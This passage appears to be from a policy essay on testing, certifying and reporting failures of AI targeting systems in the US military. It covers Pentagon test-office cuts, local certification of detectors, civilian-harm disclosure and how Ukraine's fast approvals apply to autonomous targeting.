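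Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a more measurable standard. If the Pentagon waived a ban on using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, the system's error rate could not exceed that of trained human operators. The Pentagon would therefore have to measure the operators' error rate, but a system with a low average error rate could still misidentify many loaded pickups. The Senate's defence bill keeps the ban and drops the waiver.

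### Who would do the testing?

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who reports on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The cuts reduced the office's staff by about 74 per cent and its budget by about 80 per cent, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader to oversee the testing of all major weapons, most of which do not involve AI.

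The central office is valuable because it has no motive to find that a system works, while a service that has already promised the system to its commanders does. That independence matters even if, as supporters of the cuts can argue, the armed services run most of the tests themselves and a large central office duplicates their work.

There is little sign of a reversal. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The same Senate bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and targeting AI work as expected in realistic environments. Kelly's bill would go further and bar the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon until the director certifies it. With 46 people, the office could delay weapons or approve them without proper scrutiny. The December text of the defence bill covers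 the office's deputy directors and annual reports, but new deputies would not replace the testers it has lost.

The Pentagon has also cut the staff and money it devotes to civilian protection. Just Security, which gives no figures, writes that these resources have "drastically diminished" since early 2025, though the policies remain in place on paper. Civilian-protection staff would know which roads aid groups use, or that farmers in a district carry water in their pickups. Without them, testers are more likely to leave the vehicles that matter most out of their tests. Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep an office for civilian harm, but doesn't connect it to AI testing.

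### Local certification and disclosure

Under Just Security's proposal, regional commanders would approve each targeting system for local conditions, which directly addresses distribution shift. A detector approved on desert footage would need new approval before an army used it over farmland, even if nobody had changed the software.

The commander who signs the certificate probably wants the system, has no testing staff, and may be about to start an operation. Somebody outside the commander's chain of command should therefore run the trial. The certificate should state the model version, the district and season, the number of independent civilian vehicles in the trial, and the highest false-alarm rate consistent with the result. It should lapse when the model version, district or season changes. The commander would then be accountable for a specific claim, such as "fewer than 20 false alarms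 per 10,000 civilian vehicles in this valley in autumn".

Disclosure would help after something has gone wrong. Just Security wants Congress to make the Pentagon report whether targeting algorithms played a part in civilian harm, and if so which ones and when, even if they only supported a human decision. That would begin to address the lack of information about AI's role in some strikes.

The Senate and House bills would instead create systems for reporting AI failures. The Senate's would include near misses, which could make it especially useful. If the software nominates a farm pickup as a target and an operator rejects it, nobody is hurt, but the detector has still made the kind of mistake that testers need to count. Collecting every such rejection would soon show which vehicles the detector mistakes for targets. However, Just Security warns that most of the proposals track technical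 failures and few specifically require reports of harm to civilians. An attack on a civilian vehicle might never be recorded if the software worked as designed and the operator misjudged what they saw.

The military has good reason to keep thresholds, class lists and test images secret, since disclosing them could teach an enemy how to fool its software. But this is a poor reason to hide that a model nominated a particular car as a target, because an enemy would learn little from that and the victims' families may learn a great deal.

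### Can testing keep up with the war?

Slow approval can also lead to deaths. While officials study a new system, soldiers fight without it, and pilots may keep using a less accurate weapon near civilians. Ukraine has cut the approval time for unmanned systems to as little as two weeks, because electronic jamming changes so quickly that a drone can be out of date before a long test ends. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, delaying the technology by a year would have wasted thousands of drones.

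American procedures strengthen the argument. Steckler notes that the US Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to speed up the Pentagon's historically slow approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Troops who face drone attacks every day have good reason to want those weapons quickly.

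Ukraine's approach works well for piloted drones partly because their failures are easy to see. If a drone loses its signal or veers off course, the pilot knows within seconds and can tell the manufacturer that evening. Toh and Ayoub recount that American start-ups sent Ukraine drones that were error-prone and easy to jam, and that Ukrainian forces made only limited use of them. Steckler reports that some American firms later succeeded by developing and testing their systems on the battlefield.

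When a detector selects a civilian pickup as a target, nobody may complain. The drone destroys the pickup, and the log records it as a technical, a pickup fitted with a weapon. Unless somebody visits the site or examines the video, the army counts the strike as a success and may even add the footage to its training data. Battlefield use therefore leads armies to fix a faulty radio much sooner than a detector that misidentifies vehicles. Radio failures also harm the soldiers who need the drone, whereas these misidentifications harm civilians.

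Many drones fall between these cases. If a pilot chooses a tank and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres, a two-week approval is easier to defend because a person chose the target. The main test is whether the software stays on that tank when a civilian lorry passes in front of it. If the software searches for targets itself, the army needs evidence of how it classifies everything else on the road.

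Collecting that evidence need not take years. Where drones already fly, a silent trial could fit within Ukraine's two weeks, and developers could keep improving the radio, airframe and navigation in the meantime. Steckler similarly argues for modernising tests instead of eliminating them, and for investing in test sites and in teams that try to make systems fail. An army that has built those teams in peacetime can test quickly when a war starts.

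In the first days of a war, before a silent trial is possible, commanders could restrict the software to targets with few civilian look-alikes, such as missile launchers and tanks, in areas that civilians have left. They could add technicals after a trial on local pickups. Until then, they would lose some early detections of technicals, which analysts would have to find without the software.
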